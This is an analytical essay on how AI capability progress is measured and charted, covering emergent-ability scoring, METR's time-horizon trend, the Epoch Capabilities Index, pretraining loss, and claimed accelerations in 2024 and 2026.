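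A dispute about sudden gains in language models was largely about how researchers scored the models. Wei and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well, and called these abilities emergent. They plotted scores against the scale of the model, usually the computing used to train it, on a logarithmic horizontal axis. This makes a late rise look steeper because it compresses the last tenfold increase in computing. On a logarithmic axis covering five powers of ten, that increase takes up one fifth of the width, compared with nine tenths on an ordinary axis.

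Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) traced many of the sudden gains to all-or-nothing scoring. If an answer is ten symbols long and counts as correct only when every symbol is right, a model with a chance *p* of getting each symbol right scores *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 50% to 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%, the score rises from 0.1% to 11%, 35%, 60% and 90%. The model improves gradually, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit instead, many of the sudden gains became smooth curves.

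Later work found that scoring was only part of the explanation. Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text and found that some scores stayed at chance until prediction passed a threshold, even with smoother scoring. Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear in weaker models. They used the size of this shift to forecast when the ability would appear without the extra training, but only for models trained with up to about four times as much computing. Some abilities therefore seem to have thresholds, but a jump in a percentage score is poor evidence of one.

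### Three scales without a fixed top score

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, measures a model's time horizon. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define it as the time that humans typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. They timed experts on software and research tasks, ran the models on the same tasks, and related success to task length:

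ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *β*(ln *h* − ln *t*).

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human two hours. The calculation doesn't include how long the model itself works.

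The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is based on Ho and colleagues' S-shaped formula. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which put models with no benchmark in common on one scale. Like Nordhaus's series for computing, the index is chained. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, and the published version sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of 2025 at 150.

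Pretraining loss measures how well a language model predicts text after the first stage of its training. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token coming next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 4 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens.

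| Scale | Usual vertical axis | Meaning of a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Logarithmic | Task length grows by a constant percentage |
| Epoch index | Ordinary | The odds of success on a given benchmark grow by a constant percentage |
| Pretraining loss | Ordinary | Perplexity falls by a constant percentage |

In two of these charts, the researchers took the logarithm first and plotted the result on a linear axis. Putting the Epoch index on a logarithmic axis would take the logarithm twice.

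The scales also have different limits. Text is never fully predictable, so loss must level off above zero. The time horizon and the Epoch index have no built-in maximum, but both need tests that the best models still sometimes fail.

### The break of 2024

Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the best models and estimated from the data where the lines met. The break came in April 2024, when the slope rose 1.95-fold, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. On its own, this is weak evidence of an acceleration. They had decided to count only accelerations of at least twofold, so this one narrowly missed their threshold. When they ran the method on simulated histories with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise level and the observation period.

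Time horizons began doubling faster at about the same time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. The four-month estimate was speculative because it was based on only six data points, as the forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out. The post puts the doubling time for later models at about 3.5 months.

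The two measures can be compared directly. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85) with the formula

time horizon = *e*^(3.69*C* − 4.58).

With this formula, a slope of 0.352 units a year implies that horizons double every 6.4 months, and a slope of 0.689 implies that they double every 3.3 months. The measures agree well, but they aren't independent, because they cover many of the same models and both depend heavily on tests with clear right answers.

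A broader test by Epoch AI in April 2026 compared how well eight curves forecast the next six months. On the Epoch index, the time horizon and a mathematics index, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models, which companies began releasing in late 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. They started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Because separate lines don't have to meet, they can show a jump as well as a kink. However, several smoothly accelerating curves forecast nearly as well, so the test can't establish the exact shape.

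Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so Epoch could have missed an acceleration. The acceleration may be largely confined to programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can use the results to train models.

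The 2024 break also looks different for individual companies. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, that the acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed and its models took the lead, so the record series, which follows whichever company is ahead, steepened too. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled.

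The later break has caused more alarm because AI agents were by then helping to develop new models. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's own index had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought that AI had probably caused much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may instead have expanded its training of reasoning models a year after OpenAI did.

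The public data can't settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it was open to more than one interpretation. The shape of the break is also uncertain. METR rejected the idea that the change was only a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with different trend lines and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted quite well.

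### Time horizons up to November 2026

The table gives some published estimates. They come from different versions of METR's test, so small differences between them mean little.

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
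| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About one work week |

The last figure comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year, or a logarithmic rate of 2.3, nearly six times the rate for AI chips' performance per dollar.

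The faster trend has forecast the past year much better than the old one. Starting from 5 hours in November 2025, doubling every seven months would have led to about 16 hours a year later, and doubling every four months to 40 hours, a normal work week. In January 2026, Cotra predicted 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, Cotra, who now works at METR, already considered this forecast much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

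The measurements have become less precise as the horizons have grown. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. METR had expanded its task set in January 2026 and then re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the old uncertainty ranges (METR, 2026). The November update added much longer tasks, but the times humans need to complete them are estimates.

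### Whether the curve is levelling off

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that an S-curve fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential. They fitted the curve to 15 leading models released between 2019 and November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth in minutes stops accelerating, fell on 6 June 2025. They presented the S-curve as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and accepted that exponential growth might continue.

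Later models have ruled out this particular curve. An S-curve of this kind is symmetrical, so its ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. The o3 model, released seven weeks before that point, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, which suggests a ceiling of around four hours. Opus 4.5 exceeded that ceiling with a horizon of about five hours, and even the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6 is above it. A work week is ten times as long as the ceiling.

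The S-curve failed partly because Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, whereas METR fits a line to the logarithms. An estimate that misses o3 by 10% is off by 11 minutes and adds 121 to the sum of squared errors, while putting GPT-4 at 2 minutes instead of 4 adds only 4. The latest few models therefore determined almost the whole shape, despite the years of exponential growth before them. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues note that the two curves were fitted to different targets.

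Their more interesting proposal treats progress as the product of separate S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning:

time horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning).

The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. As in Kurzweil's account of computing, continued growth depends on successive breakthroughs. The estimated inflection points were November 2024 for the basic models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

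Multiplying S-curves can't by itself produce an upward kink, because on a logarithmic axis each S-curve flattens throughout its rise, and so does their product. The 2024 speed-up appears in this model only because reasoning switches on when the first reasoning models appear. The model can therefore describe a breakthrough after it has happened but can't predict when the next will come.

The forecast for reasoning is harder to check. Once an S-curve passes its inflection point, it can at most double, so reasoning should have contributed less and less to growth after June 2026. METR's November update shows no slowdown, but it covers only a few months after that date, and its longest horizons are the least certain. Another breakthrough could also explain continued growth, which makes the model as hard to refute as Kurzweil's.

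### Whether a doubling always means the same thing

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) questions the units of METR's chart. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this line with a flexible curve and fitted it to 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose almost in a straight line outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same vertical distance on the chart.

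This could have exaggerated the acceleration of 2024. GPT-4 was at 4 minutes in 2023 and o3 was at nearly two hours in 2025, so the leading models crossed most of the flat stretch between those dates. But if the flat stretch were the main cause, growth should have slowed once models passed 30 minutes, and it did not. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their correction mainly affects how much weight to give any one doubling.

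Human times are another weak point. About four people attempted a typical task, and for 29% of the tasks METR used an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a consistent error in human times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and that counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. As with the misplaced axis on Nordhaus's cost chart, an error that affects every point equally doesn't change the slope.

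The slope would change if the error grew with task length. For example, METR may have used stronger experts for harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

When METR applied its method beyond software, time horizons for mathematics were similar, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Tests tend to be tidier than real work. A study listed in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular software test.

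Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data on work inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the horizons implied by METR's trend were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam also finds a difference in growth rate. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicted, so the gap is widening. The comparison is rough, because it uses horizons estimated from Epoch index scores rather than METR's own measurements, and four months is a short period. Even so, it is a good reason not to read the chart as a forecast of how much office work AI can take over. Similarly, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for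 employees.

### The fall in pretraining loss since early 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected lines to these losses, with the lines meeting in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, so perplexity fell by about 2% a year and then 14%. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the amount of computing and data, would suggest a slowdown instead.

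This measure misses much of the progress made during the flat stretch before 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in response to OpenAI's, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all.

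*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If these are points on Epoch's scale, the 22-point difference equals more than a year and a half of progress at the recent rate, none of which appears on the loss curve.

OpenAI may also have been catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model from about March 2026 combined the research from that period. The steep fall would then be a delayed gain, and the rate should drop once OpenAI has caught up. Kinks in a company's results can come from its own failures as well as from faster research, and a few more models should show which explanation is better here.

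Measurement problems could have contributed too. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divided text into tokens, starting with GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later fall look steeper, but it could not explain the fall after February 2026 itself. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small.

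The other measures show no matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a possible explanation that METR researchers published as a hypothesis on 5 December. Models differ in how well they use a long written answer, so a model that predicts each token better may gain less than expected on tests that allow it to write at length. METR has reviewed this hypothesis less thoroughly than its main research.

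A single experiment can produce both a kink and a steady trend, depending on the measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had 20 models design experiments for eight AI research problems and compared them with human experts. It measured how good each model's final result was, and how much less computing the model needed than the expert to reach the same result. The final result, relative to the expert's, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The saving in computing doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. This is probably because results improve slowly towards the end of a long run, so a model that is only slightly better than the expert can reach the expert's final result much earlier, with far less computing.

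### How far ahead of trend one model can be

Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. The previous record was 169, by GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gain of 5 points equals

5/14 = 0.36 years,

or a little over four months of progress. The time between the two releases still has to come off. If they were two months apart, for example, Fable 5.2 was just over two months ahead of trend.

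The lead is larger when measured over a longer period. In March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, Epoch AI put the record at 158.55. Eight months later, Fable 5.2 scored about 15.5 points higher, which puts it about five months ahead of trend. This may overstate the lead, since the March score was uncertain by a few points and Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results come in. The next table compares this lead with those on the other two scales.

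| Measure | Earlier trend | Recent change | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Down 0.022 a year | Down 0.117 in nine months | 4.6 |
| Epoch index | Up 14 points a year | Up 15.5 points in eight months | 0.4 |
| Time horizon, trend since 2019 | Doubling every 7 months | Up 8-fold in a year | 0.75 |
| Time horizon, trend since 2024 | Doubling every 4 months | Up 8-fold in a year | 0 |

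(The loss figure assumes that the rate since February 2026 continued until mid-November. The time horizon figures compare 5 hours with a 40-hour work week.)

Pretraining loss has by far the largest lead, 4.6 years, because its earlier trend was so slow. Perplexity fell by 11%. If gw is right that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled, the earlier trend is a poor guide to normal progress, and the 4.6-year estimate is too high.

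None of these leads comes close to ten years, the threshold AI Impacts used for jumps. Fast-moving metrics can hardly ever reach that threshold. To get ten years ahead on the Epoch index, a model would have to gain 140 points at once, seven times the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Even on the slower trend, the time horizon would have to increase 145,000-fold at once, so a model that could do one-hour tasks would have to be followed immediately by one that could do tasks of about 70 working years.
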